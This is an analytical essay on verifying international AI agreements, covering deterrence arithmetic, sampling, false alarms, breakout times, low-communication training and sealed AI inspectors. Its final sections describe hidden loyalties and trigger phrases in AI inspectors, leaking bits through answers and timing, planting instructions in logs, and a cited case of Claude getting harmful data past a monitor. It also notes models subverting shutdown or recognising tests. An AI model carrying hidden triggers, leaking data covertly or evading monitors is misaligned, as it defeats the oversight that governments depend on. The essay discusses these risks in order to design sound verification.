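A simpler calculation than Coe and Vaynman's shows how much detection this takes. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody notices, and loses L if the verifier catches it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings the state an average of (1 − p) × G − p × L. Cheating doesn't pay if this is below zero, which happens when

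p > G / (G + L)

If a state would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose by being caught, a detection chance above 50 percent is enough to deter it. If the loss is four times the gain, anything above 20 percent is enough. If the gain is nine times the loss, the verifier needs more than 90 percent, which is about what the IAEA aims for. Cankaya uses a similar rule from cryptography as a basis for designing AI verification. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret is easier to deal with than an open attacker, because a single failure exposes it.

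A potential cheater decides based on its own estimates of p, G and L, which may differ from the verifier's. Krass notes that keeping some monitoring capabilities secret can add to deterrence, since a violator can't be sure what it has to evade.

Governments can also reduce the gain from cheating. When the Senate considered New START, defense officials pointed out that the United States could quickly load stored warheads onto its missiles if Russia broke the treaty. A violation would have gained Russia little. Similarly, in an AI agreement, a country that could quickly restart its own training would reduce the value of a rival's secret training run.

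Deterrence becomes much harder if a government thinks that the first country to build a superintelligent system will permanently dominate the others. If the gain from cheating (G) is 1,000 times the loss from being caught (L), the verifier needs a detection chance above 99.9 percent, and nobody has shown that a whole verification system for AI could achieve that. The threatened loss may also shrink, because a state won't fear sanctions from countries it expects to dominate. Daley adds that a country with a large lead would have little reason to accept monitoring.

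But even a decisive advantage has to be discounted by the chance of gaining it. A secret project has fewer chips and people, and may well fail. If its chance of success is 1 percent, a gain of 1,000 times L counts as only 10 times L, and a detection chance of about 91 percent is enough. A government that expected to lose control of a superintelligent system would expect to gain even less. Beliefs about what advanced AI will do therefore affect the required standard at least as much as sensor quality does.

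The formula also assumes that a state gains nothing from a violation once it is caught. If detection comes late and the state keeps a share k of its gain, the required chance of detection rises to G / ((1 − k) × G + L). Suppose the gain G is twice the loss L. If the state keeps nothing, the chance of detection must be more than 67 percent. If it keeps half the gain, even certain detection only makes cheating break even. For a finished model that the state can copy and hide, k could be close to 1.

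### What a sample can show

The random checks proposed for training records and chatbot answers work well when violations are common. Suppose 1 percent of a company's records are false and each check reliably detects a false one. The chance that 299 random checks find none is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This is true whether the company has a hundred thousand records or a billion.

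If only one record in 1,000 is false, the verifier needs 2,995 checks for the same confidence. A clean sample therefore shows that large-scale falsification is unlikely, but the parties still have to decide how much falsification would matter.

New START relied on very small samples. Each year, American inspectors could count the warheads on up to ten Russian missiles. If Russia had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random inspections would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. If it had done so on only 2 percent, the chance would have been 18 percent. Inspectors were therefore most likely to catch large violations, which also mattered most.

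Finding a discrepancy doesn't always prove cheating. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee gives the example of a missile with more warheads than Russia had declared for it. If other missiles of the same type legally carried the higher number, one such discrepancy could result from a clerical error, but several would suggest a deliberate violation.

Sampling also works less well if a violator can practice. Cankaya warns that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system, test its methods on it in secret, and then use only those that worked reliably. A method that fools one check might then fool every check of the same kind, so an estimate based on the number of checks would overstate the chance of detection.

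### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose one of 1,000 data centers is cheating. The verifier's test raises an alarm at a cheating site 90 percent of the time and at an honest site 1 percent of the time. Testing all 1,000 sites produces, on average, 0.9 true alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 8 percent of the alarms are true. If a government treated every alarm as a violation, most of its accusations would be false.

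A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 89 percent of the sites that fail both are cheating. But requiring a site to fail both lowers the chance of catching the cheater from 90 to 81 percent. The errors may also not be independent, since one software fault could cause false alarms in both tests. Baker suggests using cheap tests widely and expensive, more reliable ones only where the cheap tests raise suspicion, much as doctors do in disease screening.

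Adding more kinds of monitoring has the opposite effect if the verifier reacts to an alarm from any of them. Six independent kinds of monitoring that each catch a cheater 40 percent of the time would together catch it 95 percent of the time. But if each also had a 1 percent false-alarm rate, nearly 6 percent of honest sites would set off at least one alarm. Among the 1,000 sites, fewer than 2 percent of those with an alarm would be cheating, which illustrates Krass's warning.

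False alarms also weaken deterrence. Cankaya points out that a violator can dismiss a real discovery as a malfunction if everyone knows malfunctions are common. The p in the deterrence formula is therefore the chance that the verifier both notices the violation and convinces the governments that must act on it. Overconfidence can be just as damaging, as when American officials misjudged Iraq.

Verifiers can deal with this by requiring little evidence to ask a question and much more to make an accusation. Milburn and Watman argued that suspicion was enough for the United States to raise a matter with the Soviet Union, whose answer would itself be evidence. The IAEA usually starts by asking the state to explain an anomaly, then may repeat its measurements or request extra access. It can report a state for making verification impossible, even without proof that material has gone missing. For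 AI, a strange power reading might lead first to a request for logs, then to recomputation, and only then to an inspection, though each step takes time.

### How long a violator needs

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of the violation, to reach the prohibited result. For a training run on hidden chips, it is roughly

breakout time = compute needed / (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

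Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in use. The examples below assume 40 percent utilization and chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, provides a target that reflects today's hardware. On the same assumptions, a site of that size could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. This is an estimate of the site's capacity, not the size of a known training run. The table compares it with two smaller targets.

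| Compute needed | With 20,000 hidden chips | With 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 14 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years | 145 days |
| 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 90 days at a site like Colossus 2 | 13.5 years | 2.7 years |

A count of a country's chips could easily miss 100,000, so the right-hand column is realistic. Whether missing that many is tolerable depends on the size of the training run the violator attempts. A secret attempt to match the largest run would take years and give the verifier many chances to notice. The violator could finish a run at the EU's threshold before anyone could arrange an inspection. Real breakout times may be longer if the hidden chips are scattered across buildings and have to communicate over slow links.

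These times may also be much shorter, because a violator rarely starts from nothing. Suppose a developer stopped a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it was 80 percent complete and kept a copy of the weights. With 100,000 chips, finishing the run would take 29 days. A state that has hidden or stolen the weights of a finished model needs no training time. Better algorithms that cut the compute needed tenfold would also reduce the 2.7 years in the table to about 100 days.

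A state could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips. With a million chips, it would need about two weeks to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 100 days to reach the largest target. The verifier would notice on the first day, but that would help only if other countries could respond quickly. New START limited launchers that were not in use to keep either side from rapidly expanding its deployed forces. A limit on the total number of chips would likewise be meant to slow a breakout.

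### Finding out in time

Other governments need time to act after they detect cheating, so detection time plus response time must be shorter than breakout time. When the Senate approved New START, it required the president to certify every year that American monitoring would give "timely warning" if Russia prepared to exceed the treaty's limits, according to the resolution published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

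How well a monitoring system works depends on the violator's head start. Suppose a violation takes 145 days to complete and other governments need 55 days to respond. The verifier then has 90 days to find and confirm the violation. If it checks once a month and each check has an independent 30 percent chance of success, three checks give it a 66 percent chance. A violator with 20,000 chips needs two years, which leaves time for 22 checks and makes detection almost certain. A violator who starts from the saved weights needs only 29 days, so even discovery on the first day would come too late for governments to respond.

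Past delays have often been longer than these deadlines. American intelligence took 18 months to notice the Krasnoyarsk radar, which is long enough to complete the 145-day run three times. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 countries with the stronger safeguards. Such delays may be acceptable when a weapons program takes many years.

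Treaties can shorten detection time by requiring advance notice. Under New START, Russia had to announce each new solid-fueled missile at least 48 hours before it left the factory, so that American satellites could watch. An AI agreement could require similar notice before a shipment of chips or a large training run. This would help most at declared sites, where any activity without a matching notice would immediately be suspect.

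Daley argues that a system that discovers a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring that produces evidence during the run, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that can start small. Inspectors may need to find cheating even before the run ends, because a partly trained model can already be useful.

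How quickly other countries can respond to cheating depends partly on how many chips they have kept. A country with a million chips in monitored data centers could match a secret run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, if it had the code and data ready. This ability to catch up would make cheating less attractive. But the same chips would also let that country openly break the agreement and complete a run of that size in about two weeks. A tighter limit on chips would therefore give everyone more warning of an open violation, but would also slow their response to a secret one.

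## Should an agreement prohibit only what can be verified?

Daley recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union left underground tests out of their 1963 test ban because they could not agree on inspections, which were also a chance to spy. The treaty, which Britain also signed, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. But in 1972 they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons everywhere without providing for any inspections.

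Governments negotiating about AI face the same choice, because some of the rules they might want most are among the hardest to check. They could ban only what inspectors can verify, or ban whatever is dangerous and accept that some violations will go undetected. They could also ban dangerous activities and check something related that is easier to observe, such as compute.

### The case for checkable rules

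Wasil and colleagues think nations may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. One reason is that an unverifiable rule gives an advantage to any state willing to break it. If the chance of detection is close to zero, a state can expect to gain from cheating however heavy the penalty, while an honest state bears all the disadvantages of restraint.

The standard example is the Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention and built up a huge secret weapons program under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but couldn't prove it, and a formal complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia admitted the program only in 1992.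 The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so for two decades the Soviet Union had a kind of weapon that the United States had given up.

An unverifiable ban also makes states suspect others that comply. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention gave the Americans no way to show otherwise. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Russia offered no convincing evidence, but there were no inspectors to settle the matter.

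Critics of unverifiable bans also argue that if everyone believes one rule is being broken, the rest of the agreement loses credibility. The evidence for this is weaker. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention and still signed the 1987 missile treaty with it, though the treaty was a separate agreement with its own inspections.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty shows what a verifiable ban can achieve. All three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout declined. But the United States and the Soviet Union then carried out more than a thousand tests underground, so the treaty did little to slow the development of new weapons. An AI agreement that prohibits only what can be verified might similarly push developers toward work that inspectors can't see, such as training on many small clusters.

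### What an uncheckable ban can still do

Harack and colleagues exclude from their study agreements that are only about beliefs or intentions, because no observation could show a breach. They accept that such declarations can still help build and maintain norms. More than 180 states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and most have never faced a credible accusation of breaking it. Without inspections, nobody can say how many of these states comply.

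The convention also requires each government to prohibit biological weapons on its own territory. A similar duty could matter a lot for AI, because private companies build most of the leading models. A government that wants to comply can search a company's offices and question its staff under oath, which foreign inspectors usually can't do. The rule would then restrain companies even if it didn't restrain a dishonest government.

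A ban also gives whistleblowers a rule to cite. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts whistleblower protections among verification mechanisms, since employees can confirm or contradict what their employer says. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons program. The program violated a ban the Soviet Union had signed, so the British and American governments could demand an explanation, and their experts visited several sites in 1991.

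But the defection came about 15 years after the program began to expand. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be useful in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in secret government projects. A state can choose loyal staff, hide the work from everyone else and threaten people's families. A ban that relies on whistleblowers therefore constrains an open country more than a closed one, which is what a government worried about cheating would fear.

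A rule is also called unverifiable if inspectors can prove a violation but not compliance. A defector could prove that the Soviet Union had a weapons program, but no visitor could have proved that it had none. Limits on what a model can do have the same problem, because a test that doesn't find a capability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. Proof of a violation can justify punishment, but states can't confirm that a rival is complying, so such a rule is a poor basis for an agreement in which each side holds back only because the other does.

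### Banning the harm and checking a proxy

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 combines a broad ban with narrower checks. It forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors track their uranium and plutonium. These materials are a very good proxy for weapons building, since nobody can build a bomb without them. The broad ban still matters when the checks fail. Iraq's secret weapons program violated the treaty even though inspectors had been watching other buildings.

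If an agreement limits a poor proxy for a danger, the danger can grow while every party complies. In 1972 the first SALT agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both countries then fitted more of their missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads without breaking the limit.

Compute is probably more like launchers than plutonium, because better algorithms keep reducing the amount a dangerous model needs, and companies design products around whatever a rule measures. Harack and colleagues give the example of Nvidia, which developed new chips specifically for China after the United States restricted sales of its existing ones.

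A compute limit also stops large models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous. Suppose developers plan 20 models above the limit, of which 5 would be dangerous, and 500 below it, of which 10 would be dangerous. The table compares three rules, assuming that the verifier catches 95 percent of models that exceed the limit but can recognize only 30 percent of dangerous models.

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped, out of 15 | Harmless models stopped |
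|---|---|---|
| Compute limit only | 4.75 | 14.25 |
| Ban on dangerous models only | 4.5 | None, if inspectors never misjudge a harmless model |
| Both | about 7.8 | 14.25 |

The compute limit is far easier to verify than the ban on dangerous models, but in this example it stops hardly any more of them. Having both rules works better because inspectors can still act on a small dangerous model if they happen to find one. With different numbers, either rule could stop many more dangerous models than the other, and nobody knows the real numbers.

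Baker and colleagues warn that even perfect verification of a technical rule doesn't show that the rule serves its purpose, which takes a separate analysis. They also give an example of how making a rule checkable can weaken it. Their methods could verify a rule about 90 percent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one about all of it, because a violation in the last few percent takes little compute. The effectiveness of a ban on data about dangerous pathogens could depend entirely on that last few percent.

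States can reduce the harm to innocent projects by using the proxy to trigger a review instead of a ban. Daley's example agreement would prohibit a training run above a set amount of compute only if the developer did not declare it or did not allow monitoring. A harmless large model could then go ahead. Daley presents this as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, since it gives each side warning of what the other is doing without stopping either.

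Proxies also differ in how much sensitive information they reveal. Harack and colleagues distinguish blunt mechanisms, such as limits on how owners may connect their chips, from fine-grained checks on individual training runs. Inspectors can verify the blunt ones without learning anything sensitive. But blunt mechanisms would probably only make very large models slower and more expensive to build, and they would hamper permitted work too. Banning such models would probably require the fine-grained checks, which need access to much more sensitive information.

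### Which agreements could states verify?

If states prohibited only what they can verify today, they would have almost no rules on how anyone develops AI. Harack and colleagues rated six examples of agreements in July 2025:

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
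| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to dangerous computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The limits on sharing knowledge or chips are political, because a state that shares them has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse them. Pooling resources gets the best rating because members of a joint institution can normally see how it uses their contributions. A promise to build the riskiest systems only in a joint project would be much harder to verify, since someone would have to check that nobody was building them elsewhere.

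The ratings are specialists' judgments, not measurements. The study makes pessimistic assumptions. For example, it assumes that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. But the "yes" for data centers depends on a neutral data center that both sides trust, and Harack and colleagues say it isn't yet clear that anyone can build one. They estimate that a crash program could cover a few important data centers in about a year, and that broader coverage would take one to three years of intense work. More than a year after that estimate, the pilots still consist of a few servers.

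A government that insists on verifiable rules therefore has to decide when they must be verifiable. It could wait for the technology, or sign a ban now and phase in the checks. The second option is consistent with the advice in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) to start with an incomplete system. Harack and colleagues suggest exempting a limited number of sites at first, or letting states register hashes of sensitive records now and open the records later, with the delay shrinking each year. Phasing in checks is a reasonable compromise if they do arrive, but the Biological Weapons Convention still has none after more than fifty years. Negotiators worked on a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

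### Bans on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently in the United States. The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against building such systems anywhere, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The bill's wording would be a poor model for those agreements.

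*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This leaves open which tasks count, how many of them a system must master, and whether it has to beat an average person or an expert. Depending on how these terms are read, the definition might cover models already on sale or might cover nothing for years. Because it includes systems that someone could easily modify, a tester would also have to rule out every ability that a little more training might bring out.

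The other definition covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could safely run the test that would settle whether a system meets this definition. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing models by their behavior, argues that such tests can't establish that a model's catastrophic abilities stay within bounds, and that research on models' inner workings isn't yet mature enough to establish it either.

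These problems are less serious in a domestic law, because a regulator can issue detailed rules and a court can decide disputed cases. Rival governments have no court that both would obey. The bill quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* would also outlaw systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. That narrower ban would be easier to apply, because testers could catch a model subverting a shutdown command, although a passing result would mean little if the model had recognized the test.

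In March, Sanders had proposed a very different ban. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new AI data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public. If countries agreed to such a rule, satellites could check much of their compliance. But the rule would block harmless projects while leaving the owners of the largest existing sites free to train whatever they liked.

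A proposal can call for verifiable limits without defining them precisely enough to verify. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes an open letter from 2023 that called for a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Inspectors can't measure "powerful" without an agreed test, but they could have checked a limit in FLOP. The same document quotes a later appeal for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The conditions for ending this ban would be as hard to verify as the ban itself, because rival governments could disagree for years about whether either condition had been met.

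The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), takes the middle course by limiting training and research, so inspectors would never have to decide whether a model was superintelligent. The treaty would restrict many harmless projects, which Scher and colleagues accept because they think the alternative risks extinction. Like the appeal, though, it would last until development can proceed without catastrophic risks, and the parties would have to agree on when that is.

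*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, relies on deterrence rather than perfect verification. Some of the proposed signs, such as an unusual rise in chip use, are fairly easy to check. Rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself is harder to check. For example, Anthropic's outside evaluators could estimate the company's speedup from AI only within a wide range.

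### A ban on self-improving AI, rewritten

Some proposals would ban *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI. Taken literally, such a ban could apply to an engineer who accepts a chatbot's correction to a line of training code. To make the ban enforceable, negotiators would have to say how much of the work AI may do and what evidence would show how much it did.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn broad goals like this into concrete claims that a verifier can check. The paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, has American, Chinese and other authors. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For a ban on recursive self-improvement, these approaches might produce claims like the following, with hypothetical numbers.

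| What the developer claims | Approach | Possible evidence | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| We have declared every cluster of more than 16 H100s | Infrastructure | Chip registry, inspections | Hidden or very small clusters |
| We registered the code for every run above 10²⁴ FLOP 30 days in advance and did not change it | Proof | Hashes, recomputation of random samples | Smaller runs; ideas that came from an AI system |
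| Our own models' internal work used at most 5 percent of our chip time | Infrastructure and proof | Network taps, compute accounting | Research requests disguised as a customer's |
| A named employee reviewed every change to the training code | Oversight | Signed approvals, interviews, whistleblowers | Approval without a real review |

These claims are much easier to check than the original ban, but a developer could truthfully make all four while a model designed most of its successor. The employee might approve thousands of changes without understanding them, and 5 percent of a very large company's chips could still support a great deal of research. The third claim would also restrict harmless internal uses, such as answering staff questions about holidays. Negotiators could keep the original ban in the treaty's main text and put the claims in an annex that they revise every year. If an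 engineer reported that nobody read the code, the developer would have broken the ban even if the employee had signed off on every change.

Shih and colleagues say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and want research on them that both countries can trust. Some Chinese experts are making a similar case within China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues for records that reveal any tampering and show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Such records could support the second and third claims, though they wouldn't show whether a human had understood the result.

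An agreement can also include terms that make checks easier. Harack and colleagues point out that the START treaty required both sides to broadcast missile test data unencrypted, and that the Open Skies Treaty legalized unarmed reconnaissance flights. An AI agreement could similarly forbid underground data centers or guarantee inspectors the right to measure a site's power supply. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Inspectors can prove that they were refused access even when they can't prove what the site contained. But a state might refuse for reasons unrelated to the ban, as Iraq did in the 1990s, and it would then be in breach without having built anything forbidden.

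## Will verification become easier or harder, and can AI do it?

Arms agreements can stay in force for decades, but an AI agreement would cover machines and methods that change every year. Better algorithms and more efficient chips make a violation smaller and easier to hide. But engineers are also improving monitoring equipment, and AI may eventually do part of the inspectors' work.

### Violations that need less and less power

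A compute limit has to fall as algorithms improve, and chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. Together, these trends reduce the power a hidden site needs. Suppose a training run takes a 100-megawatt data center today, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s. The table gives the power a run of the same length would need later to produce an equally capable model, at three possible rates of algorithmic progress.

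| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 31 MW | 10 MW | 3 MW |
| 3-fold | 21 MW | 4 MW | 0.9 MW |
| 10-fold | 6 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.02 MW |

If satellites reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, a violator could escape detection after about two years at the slowest rate and within one year at the fastest. This assumes the violator has the newest chips and algorithms. An agreement that sent every new chip to a monitored site would deny the violator the better chips, so at the middle rate the run would need 11 megawatts after two years instead of 4.

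How much this matters depends on what governments fear. If they mainly fear falling behind, they can focus on the largest sites, because developers with the most compute will probably still have the best models. If they fear a fixed ability, such as designing a pathogen, they have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

Inspectors may also have more factories to watch. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories necessary for making AI chips, but China is building up its own supply of chips and memory. If someone found a way to train advanced models on pooled gaming chips, verifiers might have to monitor equipment in people's homes too. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to pool enough chips to do this.

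Delaying an agreement makes the first count of the world's AI computing power harder. If the stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay will leave about six times as much to locate. Most of it will be in large data centers that nobody is hiding, but the same percentage error in the count will amount to about six times as much computing power.

### Training across distant sites

In ordinary training, the copies of a model exchange corrections at every step, which takes very fast links. Low-communication training allows each site to work alone for much longer. The best-known method, DiLoCo, goes through these steps:

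1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for, say, 100 steps.
2. Each site calculates how far each weight has moved and sends these changes to the others or to a hub.
3. The hub averages the changes, applies them to the shared model and sends out the result for the next round.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's inventors trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Exchanging every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold.

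Sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Participants exchanged changes to the weights every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and carried the rest over to later rounds. This reduced each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146, and a full update from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

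The finished model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. According to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*, about 20 participants each had eight Nvidia B200 chips. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the largest known training run.

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* claims the record for a newer model with 100 billion weights, trained on 48 A100 chips in five American data centers. The model is larger than Covenant-72B, but training it probably did not take more computation, since 48 A100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about two and a half years to match Covenant-72B's total.

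The compute used in such projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the most advanced models. Even so, Epoch AI doubts that the projects will catch up this decade, mainly because it expects volunteers and small companies to struggle to gather enough chips. It considers the technical problems solvable. A verifier can't count on the difficulty of gathering chips to limit a state that hides them, because that state already has the chips.

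Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, probably too little to reveal it. But dividing the chips also slows training. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of chips to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend holds, using 20 groups is like cutting it by a factor of about 1.8, so a secret run that would take 145 days at one site would take about 260. Dividing the chips therefore makes the violator harder to find but gives the verifier almost four more months to look.

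Companies have their own reasons to improve these methods. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the method, which divides the chips into groups so that when one group fails, the others can continue. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, dividing them into 16 groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 percent.

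The links between sites don't have to be very reliable either. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites training a tiny model together and found that each could miss 2 percent of the exchanges with little harm to the training. A result from such a small model is weak evidence about commercial ones, but it is consistent with the larger experiments.

Low-communication training also weakens the traffic caps that could keep monitored chips from joining a large run. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, Covenant-72B's full update would take 80 hours to send, while the compressed one would take 33 minutes. For a model with a trillion weights, the compressed update would still take more than seven hours, so a cap would slow the run without necessarily stopping it. Power meters should work as well as before, since the chips inside each site still exchange corrections at every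 step, but sites that inspectors don't know about are a larger problem.

### What could make verification easier

The biggest data centers are becoming easier to spot. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Companies build on this scale because it is efficient and they have nothing to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect that under an agreement, violators would avoid such sites and spread out their training. How easily analysts find data centers today is therefore a poor guide to how easily they would find a violation.

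New equipment could help more, but developing it takes time. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test a guard processor in less than two years and add it to existing chips. The guard would sit next to an AI chip in a sealed enclosure and could save samples of that chip's memory or control its communication with other chips. Opening the enclosure would destroy the chip. A chip that can run models but not train them would take at least two years to develop, and longer to produce in large numbers. Protecting model weights against the most capable states could take many years.

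Baker and colleagues think that security features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Chip makers would first have to adopt openly published designs that rival experts have examined. If this takes two years, every chip sold afterward has the new features, and sales keep growing at their recent pace, older chips will still provide 16 percent of all computing power two years later. At a rate of 3-fold a year, the compute needed for a given model would fall 81-fold over those four years, so the remaining old chips could still be used to do a great deal of damage. But at the recent rate of improvement, a four-year-old chip uses more than six times as much power as a new one for the same work, which makes a large collection of old chips harder to hide.

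Work on the monitoring equipment is behind schedule. Amodo divides its approach into 17 engineering tasks, of which only four are active and six have not started, according to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source test program for network taps. Cankaya adds that engineers don't yet know whether splitting the light in a fast cable would weaken the signal enough to require an amplifier, or whether factories could make enough secure taps in time.

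Before they reach an agreement, governments can speed up some of this by registering chips, paying for prototypes and hiring specialists to attack those prototypes. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax breaks or other support for universities and small companies that put their chips in large data centers, where inspectors could count them more easily. They also advise against placing AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities. Harack and colleagues agree that early research and policy can reduce the later costs and security risks of verification. Governments have much less control over better algorithms, more efficient chips and low-communication training, which companies will pursue for profit anyway.

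### AI as an inspector

Verification produces more images, logs and messages than people can read, so AI will probably have to sort them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked on machine learning to help inspectors review pictures from its surveillance cameras. In 2017 Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri had a neural network search satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. Analysts who checked the network's suggestions took 42 minutes, compared with 60 hours for a search by eye, and both methods were about 90 percent accurate. Missile sites have a distinctive layout, though, while a small data center can look like any other building. AI searches of text can also miss things, as when Anthropic's overlooked the transcripts of a fourth break-in.

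A more ambitious idea is to let an AI system read material that foreign inspectors may not see. Scher and Thiergart think that a model trusted by both sides could check complicated claims without revealing secrets, if the technology develops favorably. Two governments might first agree on a question, such as whether any of a company's internal requests asked for help designing a forbidden model. Guards would load the AI onto sealed computers in the company's building, where it would read the requests and answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". The guards would then destroy the computers' memory so that the AI, unlike a human inspector, would not retain what the requests said.

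Allowing the inspector only three possible answers limits how much information can leak. If the verifier had secretly trained the inspector to pass on information, each answer could carry at most 1.6 bits. Leaking a large model would take billions of answers, but about 160 could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The governments would therefore also have to limit the number of questions and fix when each answer is sent, so that the timing couldn't carry a message.

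The sealed room protects the company's secrets no matter who trained the inspector, but it doesn't make the answer correct. If the verifier trains the inspector, the company may fear a false accusation. If the company's government trains it, the verifier may fear a false "no". Joint training doesn't solve this, because either side could give the model a hidden loyalty, such as a habit of answering "no" whenever a certain phrase appears in the files. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, experts who looked for hidden behavior misjudged four of five models. Each government could instead bring its own inspector, and people could step in when the two disagree, though that might happen often in a serious dispute.

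The inspected company also writes much of what the inspector reads. It could plant instructions in a log, or describe forbidden research in harmless-sounding terms. If it had a copy of the inspector, it could practice until a trick worked, much as Claude learned to get harmful training data past a monitor in work by Balcells Obeso and colleagues. Keeping the inspector secret would prevent such practice, but then the company couldn't check it for bias. As a compromise, both sides might examine many possible inspectors and draw one at random on the day of the inspection.

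Once the memory is gone, nobody can review a mistake. The governments could estimate the inspector's error rate beforehand by planting violations in test files. If the inspector finds all 299 planted violations, the governments can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind, but a real violator would try to invent a different kind. The governments could also lock the evidence in the building instead of destroying it, and open it only if both agree to review a disputed answer. The company would then have to protect that evidence for years.

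Given these weaknesses, an AI inspector seems better suited to choosing which records people should examine than to deciding whether a state has broken a treaty. Daley warns that better analysis also extracts more secrets from the same records, so even using AI to choose records could raise objections.

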